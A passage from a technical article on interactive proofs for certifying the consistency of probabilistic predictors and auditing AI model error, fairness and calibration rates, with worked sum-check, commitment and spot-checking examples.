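No test of this kind can show that every entry is right. If the prover changes one entry in a million, the verifier will probably never read it. The verifier can also avoid relying on any particular entry. To find M(2, 3), it draws a random line through (2, 3), reads three other points on it and extrapolates. With the entries above,

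3 × 85 − 3 × 157 + 251 = 35.

Each of the three points is random on its own, so each is unlikely to be wrong. Repeating this on several lines and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. After the test, the verifier can treat the string as one particular polynomial, whose values at the ordinary inputs are the counts the prover has fixed.

### Turning the claims into one sum

The claim P(late | dry) = 0.1 means that ten times the count for "dry, late" equals the count for all dry days. If we move everything to one side, we get a sum that has to be zero, in which "dry, late" has a coefficient of 10 − 1 = 9 and "dry, on time" has −1. Each of the other claims also becomes a sum that has to be zero.

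The verifier now draws a random point to set the weights. At (5, 3), the point from the previous section, the weights are 8, −12, −10 and 15.

| Claim | Dry, on time | Dry, late | Rain, on time | Rain, late | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(late given dry) = 0.1 | −1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| P(late given rain) = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 2 | −12 |
| P(rain given on time) = 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 |
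| P(rain given late) = 0.8 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Weighted total | 2 | −48 | 6 | 6 | |

Multiplying each total by its count and adding the results gives 9 × 2 − 1 × 48 + 1 × 6 + 4 × 6 = 0, as it should. If some claim were false for the fixed counts, the weighted sum would be zero for at most 2/1009 of the possible draws.

Let K be the multilinear extension of the weighted totals, K(x1, x2) = 2 + 4x1 − 50x2 + 50x1x2. The prover has to show that M × K adds up to zero over the four worlds:

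1. The prover sends −30 − 70X + 130X². Its values at 0 and 1 are −30 and 30, which add up to 0 as claimed.
2. The verifier draws 2, where the polynomial is 350.
3. The prover sends −70 − 210Y + 700Y². Its values at 0 and 1 are −70 and 420, which add up to 350.
4. The verifier draws 3, where the polynomial is 5,600, or 555 modulo 1,009.
5. The verifier finds M(2, 3) = 35 from the string and computes K(2, 3) = 160 from the claims. The product is 5,600, so it accepts.

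Because the low-degree test allows M to have degree 2 in a single variable, M × K could have degree 3 in that variable. A false polynomial can then agree with the correct one at up to three points in each round, so the two rounds add at most 6/1009 to the soundness error. Adding the 2/1009 from the weights gives a total of at most about 0.8%, not counting errors in testing and reading the string. A large enough prime makes this total as small as desired.

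### What the fixed string prevents

Suppose the predictor gives P(rain | late) = 0.6 instead of 0.8. As an earlier section showed, no joint distribution then matches all four answers. If the prover uses the same counts as before, the coefficients in the last claim become −6 and 4, and the weighted sum is 150.

The prover could try sending the polynomial 0 in both rounds. Its values at 0 and 1 always add up to 0, so both checks pass. At the end the verifier computes K(2, 3), which is now 250, and needs M(2, 3) × 250 to be 0. The string was already fixed and gives M(2, 3) = 35, so the product is 8,750, or 678 modulo 1,009, and the verifier rejects. If the verifier had to ask the prover for M(2, 3) instead, the prover would answer 0 and the final check would pass.

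A prover could also cheat by filling the whole string with zeros, which makes every weighted sum zero whatever the predictor's answers are. The verifier therefore also asks for a proof that the counts add up to the stated total, here 15, using another sum-check over the same string. It should also require every condition that appears in a question to have a count of at least 1. Otherwise the prover could give a count of zero to every condition where the predictor contradicts itself, which is the loophole in weak compatibility.

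Counts also have to be nonnegative, but equations over a finite field can't enforce this because the field doesn't distinguish negative numbers from positive ones. Suppose a predictor gives rain a probability of 0.3, a late train 0.4 and both together 0.35, which is impossible. The counts 35 for "rain, late", −5 for "rain, on time", 5 for "dry, late" and 65 for "dry, on time" still satisfy every equation. Modulo 1,009, the count of −5 becomes 1,004, which is an ordinary element of the field.

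The prover therefore writes the counts in binary and puts a separate polynomial in the string for each binary digit. In the train example four digits are enough, and 9 becomes 1001. The verifier recovers M at any point by multiplying the values of the four polynomials by 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adding the results. It also has to check that each digit b is 0 or 1 in every world, which means that b² − b is zero in every world. The prover shows this by the method of random weights. With four digits no count can exceed 15, and every claim's sum lies between −135 and 135. A nonzero sum therefore can't become zero modulo 1,009.

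### What the verifier evaluates at the end

The verifier can compute K itself when there are four claims, but not when there are 2^m. The parties therefore include the m bits of the question's label in the sum, which then runs over every pair of a question and a world. After m + n rounds, only one random label and one random world remain to be checked, and neither is an ordinary string of bits.

At that point the verifier reads the count from the string and computes the coefficient by evaluating the circuits for A, B and the predictor's answer. If those circuits are deep, the verifier uses the layer-by-layer protocol from the previous section instead of evaluating them directly. Each additional check, such as the one on binary digits, ends with another random point and a few more readings of the string.

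For 100 yes-or-no variables, 60-bit counts and answers in thousandths, the sums stay below about 2^171, so a 175-bit prime is large enough. To request an entry in the string, the verifier sends 100 numbers modulo this prime, or about two kilobytes. The string has about 2^17,500 entries, too many to write down, so the proof model assumes that the string exists and that the verifier can look up any entry. An actual system has to replace the string with a cryptographic commitment to a much smaller object.

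### Adding a tolerance

So far the claims have been exact. To allow an error of up to ε in each answer, replace each equation with two inequalities:

(d − ε) × count(B) ≤ count(A and B) ≤ (d + ε) × count(B).

Sum-check proves equations rather than inequalities, so for each question the prover also includes in the string the binary digits of the distances from the middle quantity to the two limits. Ordinary binary digits can't represent a negative number, so both distances can be written this way only if both inequalities hold.

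We return to the contradictory predictor with P(rain | late) = 0.6, but now allow an error of 0.04. Counts of 10 for "rain, late", 3 for "rain, on time", 6 for "dry, late" and 39 for "dry, on time" are then good enough. The spare amounts below are in hundredths.

| Question | Predictor's answer | Answer from the counts | Spare above the lower limit | Spare below the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
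| Late given rain | 0.80 | 10/13 = 0.769 | 12 | 92 |
| Late given dry | 0.10 | 6/45 = 0.133 | 330 | 30 |
| Rain given late | 0.60 | 10/16 = 0.625 | 104 | 24 |
| Rain given on time | 0.10 | 3/42 = 0.071 | 48 | 288 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, every possible set of counts would make at least one spare amount negative, so the prover would have nothing valid to write.

Rounding the distribution to whole numbers makes it slightly less accurate. If the smallest count is 1,000, rounding changes each count by at most 0.05%, and each conditional probability by less than 0.0003. An honest prover whose distribution only just meets the tolerance might therefore fail. Das and colleagues set two thresholds to deal with a similar difficulty in proofs about computations with rounding errors. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose error is below the smaller threshold, and with high probability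 it rejects any claim whose error is above the larger one. The method gives no guarantee for errors in between.

### When a short list could replace the string

Whether a long string is needed depends on how one measures the error. Suppose the tolerance is instead a fixed amount of probability, so that P(A and B) has to be within 0.01 of d × P(B). If a joint distribution matches all the answers, a short list of worlds matches them nearly as well.

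To see why, draw k worlds at random from that distribution. For any one question, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the chance that the list misses the tolerance of 0.01 to

2 × e^(−k × 0.01² / 2).

With 2^100 questions and k = 1.41 million, these chances add up to less than 1, so some list of length k works for all the questions at once. For worlds of 100 bits, the list takes less than 18 megabytes, so the prover can send it openly. The parties then use an ordinary interactive proof, without any fixed string, to show that every question's answer fits the list.

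But a list of 1.41 million worlds contains almost none of the 2^100 kinds of day that 100 yes-or-no facts can describe. If B fully describes a day that isn't on the list, P(A and B) and P(B) are both zero, so any answer d passes. To bound the error in every conditional answer, however unlikely its condition, the prover has to give every kind of day a positive count. No list of feasible length can do that. If Σ2P and PSPACE differ, then for some predictors with zeros, no small circuit can compute the counts either.

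### Distributions that don't fit in the string

Even an exponentially long string can't encode every joint distribution, because each count must have a manageable number of digits. For Emerson's chain, where each cell is half as likely as the one before, a proof with a positive count in every cell would need counts with about 2.5 × 10^30 binary digits when n = 100. A tolerance of 0.03 in each answer hardly helps, since each cell would still have to be at least 1.7 times as likely as the next.

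If the measure averaged the errors, weighted by each condition's probability under the joint distribution, the prover could truncate the chain. If the prover keeps the first 100 cells and sets all other counts to zero, only one condition with positive probability has wrong answers. Those answers are off by 1/3, but the condition has a probability of about 2^-100, so the average error is negligible. The counts then need only 100 binary digits, but a certificate based on them would cover only 50 of the 2^100 values of x and give no assurance about the predictor's answers for the rest.

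## Can the protocol be run on a real model?

For a predictor with 100 yes-or-no variables, the protocol in the previous section requires the honest prover to write down 2^100 counts and fix a string with about 2^17,500 entries. It also assumes exact arithmetic and a verifier who can evaluate the model's circuit. Cryptography can replace the string and keep the weights secret, and recent work has made progress on rounded arithmetic. The prover's workload is the hardest obstacle to remove.

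### Doubly efficient proofs

A proof system is doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in little more time than it takes to read the input. Dishonest provers may still have unlimited computing power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's layer-by-layer protocol is doubly efficient for shallow circuits, because the prover's work is polynomial in the number of gates.

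*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends such proofs to computations that consult an oracle, a function that both parties can query without seeing how it works. The oracle might be a human reviewer who judges passages of a contract, or a large database. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove that not all such computations have efficient proofs. For example, suppose a program asks the oracle a million yes-or-no questions with unpredictable answers and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer changes the result, and a verifier who checks 1,000 answers at random has a 99.9% chance of missing the false one.

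Chen and colleagues get around the theorem for computations that tolerate some false answers. A computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output, whatever the input. The prover fixes a list of all the questions and answers and proves that the computation accepts with those answers. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them against the oracle, which takes 200 questions for ε = 1%. If at most 1% of the listed answers are false, robustness guarantees that the output is still right. If more are false, all 200 checks pass with probability at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. Asking about 2,750 questions reduces this to one in a trillion.

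Many ordinary rules aren't robust in this sense. If a rule accepts a contract when at least 90% of 10,000 answers are favourable, 51 changes can reverse the verdict on a contract with 9,050 favourable answers. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered mistakes, but the definition also allows all the changes to fall on one question. If nine people answer each of 10,000 questions and the verdict depends on every question, changing five of the 90,000 answers can reverse it. The verifier would have to check more than 36,000 answers. Exact consistency has the same problem, because changing a predictor's answers in one row among 2^100 can make a true claim false.

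Chen and colleagues' other solution needs only one query, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. For example, if the oracle returns z² modulo 17 and a program sends it 2, 5 and 8, the correct answers are 4, 8 and 13.

1. The prover fixes the polynomials G(i) = 3i − 1 and F(i) = 9i² − 6i + 1. At i = 1, 2 and 3, G gives the three questions and F gives the three answers.
2. The prover shows that the program accepts if it asks these questions and gets these answers.
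3. The verifier draws 5, and the prover reveals that G(5) = 14 and F(5) = 9.
4. The verifier asks the oracle about 14, gets 196 = 9, and accepts.

A prover who wants the third answer to be 14 could add 9(i − 1)(i − 2) to F. At i = 5 the false polynomial gives 15 instead of 9, and the verifier rejects. The two polynomials agree only at 1 and 2, so this lie succeeds with probability 2/17. In general, S questions to an oracle of degree d allow at most S × d points of agreement, a negligible fraction of a large field.

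The number of rounds in this protocol grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Its soundness depends on the short integer solution problem being hard. The problem is to multiply each column of a random table by a small integer, not all of them zero, so that every row adds up to zero modulo q. Researchers know of no fast way to solve it, even on a quantum computer.

The oracle must also answer at points such as 14, which may not correspond to any ordinary question. Chen and colleagues note that a database has a low-degree extension, but computing the extension's value at a random point requires all the entries. A human reviewer could not answer a query at such a point.

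### Why claims about every input remain expensive

In a doubly efficient proof, the prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation that settles the claim. If the claim is about one run of a model, that computation is the run itself, but if it is about all 2^100 inputs, the obvious computation is to run the model on every input. At 10^18 operations a second, even one operation per input would take about 40,000 years.

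Das and colleagues give a protocol for any computation that uses s bits of memory. The verifier's work is polynomial in s, but the prover's is exponential. The prover has to show that the computation can reach an accepting state from its starting state. State v is reachable from state u in two steps if some halfway state is one step from each. Applying the same test to two-step reachability covers 4 steps, then 8, and so on. With 200 bits of memory, the table of which states can reach which has 2^200 rows and as many columns. The protocol covers consistency with zeros, because Emerson's loop-following algorithm needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

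A cleverer protocol can't avoid this heavy computation in general. Suppose an honest prover, given only the circuits, could prove in polynomial time the consistency of any consistent pair of tables without zeros. Anyone could then decide consistency by running the prover and the verifier on one computer. Since deciding consistency is co-NP-complete, this would give a fast randomised method for every problem in co-NP, which most researchers think is impossible.

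However, a prover may know more than the circuits. An owner who designed a predictor to be consistent might have a formal proof of consistency that a program can check in a billion steps. A 1992 protocol by Kilian, which Chen and colleagues use as a component, lets the owner convince a client that such a proof exists and that the owner has it, without sending the proof. The owner's work then depends on how many steps it takes to check the proof, not on the number of inputs. But ordinary training doesn't produce formal proofs, and if NP and co-NP differ, some consistent predictors have no short proof.

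### Replacing the string with a commitment

The prover can fix a long string by sending a commitment, a short value that prevents it from changing the string later. One common method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into, say, 32 bytes. Nobody should be able to find two texts with the same hash, although such pairs exist. To commit to eight entries, the prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in neighbouring pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. It sends the root to the verifier.

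To reveal the third entry, the prover sends it with three hashes: one for the fourth entry, one for the first two together, and one for the last four together. The verifier recomputes the root and compares it with the one it already has. For a billion entries, 30 hashes are enough, and they take up just under a kilobyte. The verifier chooses which entries to open only after it has the root, so the prover can't tailor the string to those entries.

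Opening one entry among 2^17,500 would take only 17,500 hashes, or 560 kilobytes, but no prover could build the hash tree. A polynomial commitment avoids this by fixing the polynomial itself instead of a table of its values. In the train example, the polynomial M has 4 coefficients, but its table has 1,018,081 entries. The prover sends a short proof of correctness with each value it reveals. The verifier need not test whether the string is close to a low-degree polynomial, because the scheme accepts only polynomials of limited degree.

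This reduces 2^17,500 entries to about 2^100 coefficients, which is still far too many. For 30 yes-or-no variables, the number is about a billion, and storing a 60-bit count for every world would take 8 gigabytes.

Soundness now holds only against provers with limited computing power. There are more long strings than 32-byte roots, so many strings share a root. A prover with unlimited power could find two strings with the same root and choose which one to open after seeing the verifier's question. For the contradictory predictor in the previous section, the final check passed only if M(2, 3) was 0, but the fixed string gave 35. A prover who could also open the commitment to a string that gave 0 would pass.

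With a good 32-byte hash function, finding two texts with the same hash takes about 2^128 attempts, or around 10 million years at 10^24 attempts a second. In a live proof, the prover has to break the commitment before the conversation ends, so a verifier who took part today can still rely on the result even if someone finds a faster attack ten years later.

Proving that a suitable string matching the root exists may establish very little, because so many strings match it. Chen and colleagues therefore use an argument of knowledge, which shows that the prover has such a string. Proving this property means showing that anyone who could rerun a successful prover from an earlier point with different random questions could reconstruct the string from its answers.

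Commitments can also replace the verifier's copy of the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines a protocol in which the owner commits to a model once. For each query, the prover sends a message, receives a random challenge and sends a second message. The verifier uses this exchange and the commitment to check that the answer is the committed model's output. In a consistency proof, the owner can commit to the polynomial for the weights and then open the commitment at the random points the final check needs.

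### Rounded arithmetic

Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same weights.

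Many proof systems for machine learning convert a model's numbers to scaled integers and prove the rounded computation exactly, in a finite field. Rounding adds to the prover's work. For example, dropping the last eight bits of a number isn't a low-degree operation, so the prover may have to supply those bits and prove that each is 0 or 1. Das and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't directly show how close the rounded output is to the exact one.

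*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the proof so that both parties can use approximate arithmetic. The prover claims that a sum is approximately some number, and in each round the verifier accepts a small discrepancy δ. If the initial claim is wrong by much more than δ, the verifier is very likely to reject it.

Das and colleagues extend this method from sums to circuits. A verifier that allows small discrepancies can miss a lie if the false polynomial is close to the correct one at the random point. Das and colleagues therefore draw the random points from the unit circle, the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. Powers of these numbers also have size 1, so multiplying an error by them doesn't change its size.

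Let f be the difference between the two polynomials, with degree at most D, and let M be its largest size on the circle. For a random r among N evenly spaced points on the circle and any α between 0 and 1, Das and colleagues prove that

Pr[|f(r)| ≤ αM] ≤ D × (α^(1/D) + 1/N).

If the degree is 2, α is one millionth and N is large, there is at most about a 0.2% chance that a millionth or less of the largest difference survives.

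The layer-by-layer protocol must also combine two claims about the next layer into one. The usual method uses a line through two points, but most of that line lies off the circle. Das and colleagues instead add the first claimed value to λ times the second, where λ is a random point on the circle. The prover must state both values before it sees λ. If the values are wrong by 0.01 and −0.01, the errors cancel at λ = 1, but for a random λ the combined error is below 0.0001 only about 0.3% of the time.

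A dishonest prover's error can still shrink a little in every round until it falls below the tolerance. Das and colleagues therefore work backward from the last check, computing how large an error must be at each step for the verifier to eventually catch it. This calculation uses Δ, the larger of the two thresholds from the previous section, to derive the smaller one, Δ0. An honest prover's error must stay within Δ0.

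When each coordinate of a gate's label has two possible values, every round of sum-check can multiply the ratio between these thresholds, Δ/Δ0, by 18/α. A circuit with ten layers of a million gates takes about 600 rounds. For a soundness error of 1%, α has to be about 1.7 × 10^-11, so each round adds about 40 bits to the precision required, and all 600 add about 24,000. Language models often use 16-bit numbers. The 24,000 bits are sufficient for the theorem, and a tighter analysis might require fewer, but the bound grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

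An honest owner would therefore have to recompute the model's output much more precisely than it does when serving customers. It could prove the precise value, and a client could then check that the answer it received was close enough. Given sufficiently accurate values for all S gates, the prover can write its messages with S log S operations, up to a constant factor. But the circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so a gate that replaces negative numbers with zero would need a polynomial approximation or a calculation on individual bits.

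Das and colleagues build the interactive PCPs from the previous section out of this protocol. The evidence must be a string of bits that enters the circuit through weighted sums, like the binary digits of the counts in the train example. The proof string must still encode all the evidence, which for 100 yes-or-no variables is far too much to write down.

### Keeping the model secret

A company may be willing to prove something about its model but not to reveal the weights. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The cola test is zero-knowledge for an honest host, who already knows which brand is in each glass and learns only that the taster can tell them apart.

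Sum-check doesn't have this property, because the prover's polynomials can reveal information about hidden data. In Das and colleagues' protocol, the prover instead sends commitments to its messages, then proves at the end that the hidden messages would have made the verifier accept. This proof is relatively small because it covers only the verifier's checks, not the original computation.

To give the last proof without opening the messages, the prover simulates five people who each hold a random-looking share of the secret and carry out the checks together. It commits to a record of what each person sees, and the verifier picks two people at random and inspects their records. Any two records reveal nothing about the secret, but if the claim is false, at least one pair of records is inconsistent. The verifier picks each pair with probability at least 1/16, so 35 repetitions reduce the chance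 of missing a false claim to about 10%, apart from a tiny chance that the commitments fail. Repeating the whole protocol reduces the error further.

Proofs of consistency can use such methods because the specification and the model are both circuits. Claims that depend on an oracle are different, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows. In one of its examples, an AI system designs a drug molecule, and the system's owner wants to prove that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests without revealing its structure. To check a test result, the verifier would have to submit the molecule to the laboratory.

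They prove this formally using a table of random bits, with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test. A molecule passes if its row contains only zeros. With 100 tests and 2^100 molecules, there is about a 37% chance that none passes. A dishonest prover can pick any row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise follow the honest prover's instructions. The verifier can detect this only by querying the oracle about that row, so it has to learn which molecule the prover chose. It therefore learns an honest prover's secret molecule in the same way.

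The theorem applies even if both parties can do much more work than the original computation requires. It also rules out a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but not all of it. The same limit applies to debate, in which two provers argue opposite sides. If both provers know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, then by a similar argument the other prover or the verifier can learn it.

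Secrecy becomes possible if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check who produced a message. The laboratory signs each question together with its result, and the prover shows in zero knowledge that it holds signed results that satisfy the claim. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation with an oracle if suitable hash functions exist, and that the verifier's work remains small. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and the verifier must trust it to sign only genuine results and protect its signing key. An auditor whose definition of harm depends on human raters could use the same arrangement, with the raters signing their judgments.

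### Measured costs

It is unclear whether anyone has run a consistency proof on a whole model. Chen and colleagues leave experiments to future work, and Das and colleagues give mathematical bounds rather than running times. The closest measurements are for proofs that a model computed one output. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model took less than 15 minutes on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and kept the weights secret. Newer systems may be faster.

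At 15 minutes per input, one such processor would need about 11 days to separately prove the model's run on every possible input made up of 10 yes-or-no facts. It would need 30 years for 20 facts and more than 30,000 years for 30 facts. These proofs would establish only the model's outputs, and the prover would still have to show that those outputs fit one joint distribution. Proving many runs together could reduce the work because they all use the same weights, but with the general methods described here, the work would still roughly double with each added fact.

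## What can be certified from inputs and outputs alone?

The last step of a consistency proof evaluates the circuit at a point that isn't an ordinary input, so a user who can only run the model can't carry it out. They can still verify statistical claims, such as "the model answers 3% of customers' questions wrongly". The model's owner can do most of the work of verifying such a claim, even if the user doesn't trust the owner.

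### Claims about a rate

Couteau and colleagues consider an audit with a source of random inputs, a fixed model and a rule that marks each output 0 or 1 (for example, 1 for a wrong answer). The rate is the probability that the model's output on a random input from the source is marked 1. The model's owner claims that the rate is σ, and the auditor accepts or rejects the claim.

Sampling can't determine a rate exactly, so the auditor needs two tolerances, much like the two thresholds for computations with rounding errors. It should almost always accept an honest owner's claim if the true rate is within ε_c of σ, and almost always reject if the true rate is more than ε_f away. The difference between the two,

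g = ε_f − ε_c,

is the tolerance gap. Suppose the owner claims 3%, with tolerances of 1 and 6 percentage points, so that g is 0.05. An honest owner then passes if the true rate is between 2% and 4%, and a dishonest one fails if it is above 9%.

Even an honest owner can fail the audit through bad luck. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for rates well away from 0 and 1, the parties can rule this out only by together examining a substantial share of all possible inputs. If they have examined only a few, the rest could still bring the rate to the claimed value, so an auditor who must never reject a true claim could never reject any claim.

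### Letting the owner do most of the work

An auditor who works alone needs about 1/g² evaluations, because the random error in an average of m results shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. With the owner's help, it can use a spot-checking protocol:

1. The auditor draws m random inputs and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them, applies the rule and returns m marks.
3. The auditor rejects if the share of 1s differs from σ by more than ε_c + g/2.
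4. The auditor evaluates a few of the inputs itself, chosen at random, and rejects if any of the owner's marks is wrong.

In the example, with 16,955 inputs, the sample's error rate is within 1.25 percentage points of the true rate with probability at least 99%. When it is, a true rate above 9% means a sample rate above 7.75%. But the owner can report at most 6.5% without failing step 3, so at least 1.25% of its marks must be false. Each check in step 4 has at least that chance of finding a false mark, so the probability that all 367 checks miss is below 1%. An auditor working alone would need about 4,200 evaluations for a similar level of confidence.

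In general, the owner evaluates about 1/g² outputs and the auditor about 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on these counts by more than a constant factor. An auditor who made far fewer than 1/g evaluations would probably miss every output the owner had lied about. If the two parties together made far fewer than 1/g² evaluations, one person could play both roles and estimate the rate from fewer observations than the statistical minimum.

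### The binary-splitting check

Instead of sending every mark, the owner can state the total number of 1s and defend that number in a way that resembles sum-check. Suppose the model errs on the third, sixth and eighth of eight sample inputs, but the owner claims only one error.

1. The auditor secretly picks one of the eight positions at random.
2. The owner states how many errors each half of the sample contains. The two numbers must add up to its earlier claim.
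3. The auditor names the half that contains its position, and they split that half in the same way, until one input is left.
4. The auditor evaluates that input and compares the result with the owner's last claim.

If the owner claims one error in the first half and none in the second, its claim about the first half is true and can pass every check there. In the second half it has to keep claiming zero, so the auditor catches it at position six or eight. The chance of this is 2/8, the number of hidden errors divided by the number of inputs.

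Dividing up the lie differently would not lower that chance. Each split passes the whole discrepancy on to the two halves, and the auditor enters each half with probability proportional to the number of inputs in it, so the expected discrepancy per input stays the same down to the last step. With 16,955 inputs, one such descent takes at most 15 splits.

The auditor can evaluate only ordinary inputs, and a false mark on one input does not affect the marks on others, so the auditor has to repeat the descent about 1/g times. By comparison, a single sum-check catches almost every false claim because it draws its points from a large field.

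### Real and generated inputs

In both versions the auditor has to obtain the whole sample, even though it evaluates only a small part. If the inputs come from a real population, no prover can relieve the auditor of this work. The table leaves out constant factors.

| | Inputs the auditor obtains | Outputs the auditor evaluates | Outputs the owner evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 1/g² | 1/g² | none |
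| With the owner, real population | 1/g² | 1/g | 1/g² |
| With the owner, public generator | 1/g | 1/g | 1/g² |

To see why, suppose an owner claims that its model declines 30% of users' requests, again with tolerances of 1 and 6 points. The true rate might be 31% in one population of requests and 41% in another. If it is 41%, a dishonest owner can make up data that look like the 31% population and answer every question as an honest owner would for that population. The auditor can then tell the two apart only from the requests it collects itself. The number of random draws this takes grows as 1/g², however many rounds the conversation has and however many outputs the auditor evaluates.

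The theorem's constant is small, however, so for this example it requires only 40 samples at an error probability of 2%, while the spot-checking protocol draws 16,955. Halving g quadruples both figures, but a better protocol might need far fewer samples than this one.

The bound also doesn't apply to rates close to 0 or 1. If an owner claims that its model never gives a certain kind of bad answer, a single example refutes the claim. An auditor working alone who sees no bad answer in 90 random samples can accept, because a model that gives bad answers at a rate above 5% would pass that test less than 1% of the time. In this case, the number of samples needed grows only as 1/g.

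A public generator removes the need for a large sample. It is a program, which both parties can run, that turns a string of random bits, called a seed, into an input such as a made-up customer question. The auditor sends two random numbers a and b from a finite field, and the seeds are a × j + b for m different values of j. Any two of these seeds are independent, which is enough to keep the random error of the average small. The owner generates and evaluates all m inputs, but the auditor generates only those it checks.

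The dishonest owner's trick no longer works, because the auditor can see for itself which input belongs to each seed. But the certificate covers only generated inputs, and extending it to real ones requires a further argument.

### An audit set that many auditors can reuse

A generator also lets the owner do the work once for any number of auditors. The parties first fix the model, the generator, the rules for marking outputs and a method for turning a lottery result into seeds. The next lottery draw determines the audit set. Couteau and colleagues suggest a lottery because anyone who could rig the draw would normally have a more profitable use for that ability.

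For k criteria, the set needs at least

m = 8 ln(2k/δ) / g²

inputs, where δ is the probability that the set misrepresents any of the k rates by more than g/4. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which a single rate is off by that much with probability at most 2e^(−mg²/8). These probabilities add up to at most δ over the k criteria. For ten criteria, a failure probability of 1% and g = 0.05, this gives

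8 × ln(2000) / 0.0025 ≈ 24,323 inputs.

Extra criteria are cheap, because k appears only inside the logarithm. A thousand criteria would need 39,060 inputs.

The owner evaluates the model on the whole set and publishes its marks. Each auditor then checks positions it picks at random. With 550 evaluations, an auditor can check all ten criteria with less than a 1% chance of missing any false claim. A hundred auditors would together run 55,000 evaluations, in addition to the owner's 24,323. If each auditor worked alone, the hundred would need about 608,000 in total.

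However, an unrepresentative set from the lottery can mislead all the auditors at once, and repeating the checks won't help.

The owner must also fix its marks before it learns which positions an auditor will check, so the lottery can't replace the auditors' own secret random choices. The model must not change after the draw, because the owner could then train it to do well only on those 24,323 inputs. The owner could commit to the weights beforehand, as in the previous section, but it would then have to prove that the audited answers came from the committed model. With real data, reuse is possible only if everyone trusts the person who collects and publishes the sample.

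### When owner and auditor score outputs differently

So far, a wrong mark has been proof of a lie. If people have to judge whether an output is harmful, an honest owner's raters will sometimes disagree with the auditor's. Couteau and colleagues allow scores between 0 and 1 and assume that the two sides' scores can differ by any amount on a share ρ of the inputs, but by at most γ on the rest. The average difference is then at most

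κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

The audit still works if the tolerance gap g is greater than 2κ, because disagreement can make a true claim look worse by κ and a false claim look better by κ. This leaves a gap of η = g − 2κ.

Suppose g is 0.05, the scores are all 0 or 1, and the raters disagree on 1% of outputs. An honest owner's claims then fail about 1% of the auditor's binary-splitting checks, while a false claim fails at least about 4%. The auditor repeats the check many times and accepts if at most 2.5% fail. By the formulas in the proof, an error probability of 1% requires about 252,000 evaluations by the owner and 9,500 by the auditor, far more than if the raters always agreed. When scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the auditor draws a random threshold and counts a mismatch if the threshold falls between the two scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 mismatch 20% of the time. If the raters often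 differ slightly but seldom by much, the auditor can reduce the number of evaluations by ignoring differences of up to γ.

If the raters disagree on 2.5% of outputs, the gap has to exceed 5 percentage points. If they disagree on 10%, it has to exceed 20 points, so the auditor could no longer be sure of rejecting a claim of 3% when the true rate is 20%. This is a severe limit for contested judgments. The protocol also doesn't check that the raters disagree as rarely as the parties assume, and it certifies the rate according to the owner's raters.

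### Accuracy, fairness and calibration as rates

Many common measures of a model can be computed from a few such rates. An error rate is one such rate, and so is the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, if the rule compares each rating with a random threshold. Statistical parity between two groups takes four rates, two for each group. The first is the share of all applicants who belong to the group, and the second is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and are approved. Dividing the second by the first gives the group's approval rate.

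Approval rates are harder to estimate for small groups, because the auditor divides the share of applicants who are in the group and approved by the share who are in the group. If a group makes up 2% of applicants and the model approves half of it, those shares are 1% and 2%. An error of one percentage point in each could put the group's approval rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. To estimate the rate to within about five points, the auditor needs the shares to within about a tenth of a point. That takes about 50 times as many evaluations by the auditor, and about 2,500 times as many by the owner, as a gap of 0.05 does, unless the generator can produce members of that group directly.

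Calibration compares predictions with outcomes. A weather predictor is calibrated at 70% if it rains on 70% of the days for which it predicts a 70% chance of rain. For a stated probability t, this is the equation

P(prediction is t and the event happens) = t × P(prediction is t),

so the auditor needs two rates. It also needs to know what actually happened, which it never needs for consistency. Calibration refers to one particular source of questions and outcomes, whereas consistency requires only that some joint distribution fit all the answers.

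Neither consistency nor calibration implies the other. A predictor that gives rain and no rain 50% each every day is consistent, but it is badly calibrated in a place where it rains on 30% of days. A predictor can also be calibrated but inconsistent. Suppose air pressure is high on half of all days, when it never rains, and low on the other half, when it rains 60% of the time, so it rains on 30% of days overall. The predictor ignores the pressure when asked about rain and always answers 30%. It uses the pressure when asked whether the day will be dry, and answers 100% on high-pressure days and 40% on low-pressure days. All three numbers are perfectly calibrated, but its chances of rain and of a dry day add up to 130% on high-pressure days and 70% on low-pressure days.

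An auditor could also measure how often a model's answers are inconsistent. Each record would be a group of related questions, and the rule would mark it 1 if someone betting against the answers could guarantee a profit above some limit. The spot-checking protocol could then certify that at most, say, 3% of such groups are inconsistent. Like any random test, it couldn't show that there are no contradictions at all.

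### Proving that a model is nearly the best of its kind

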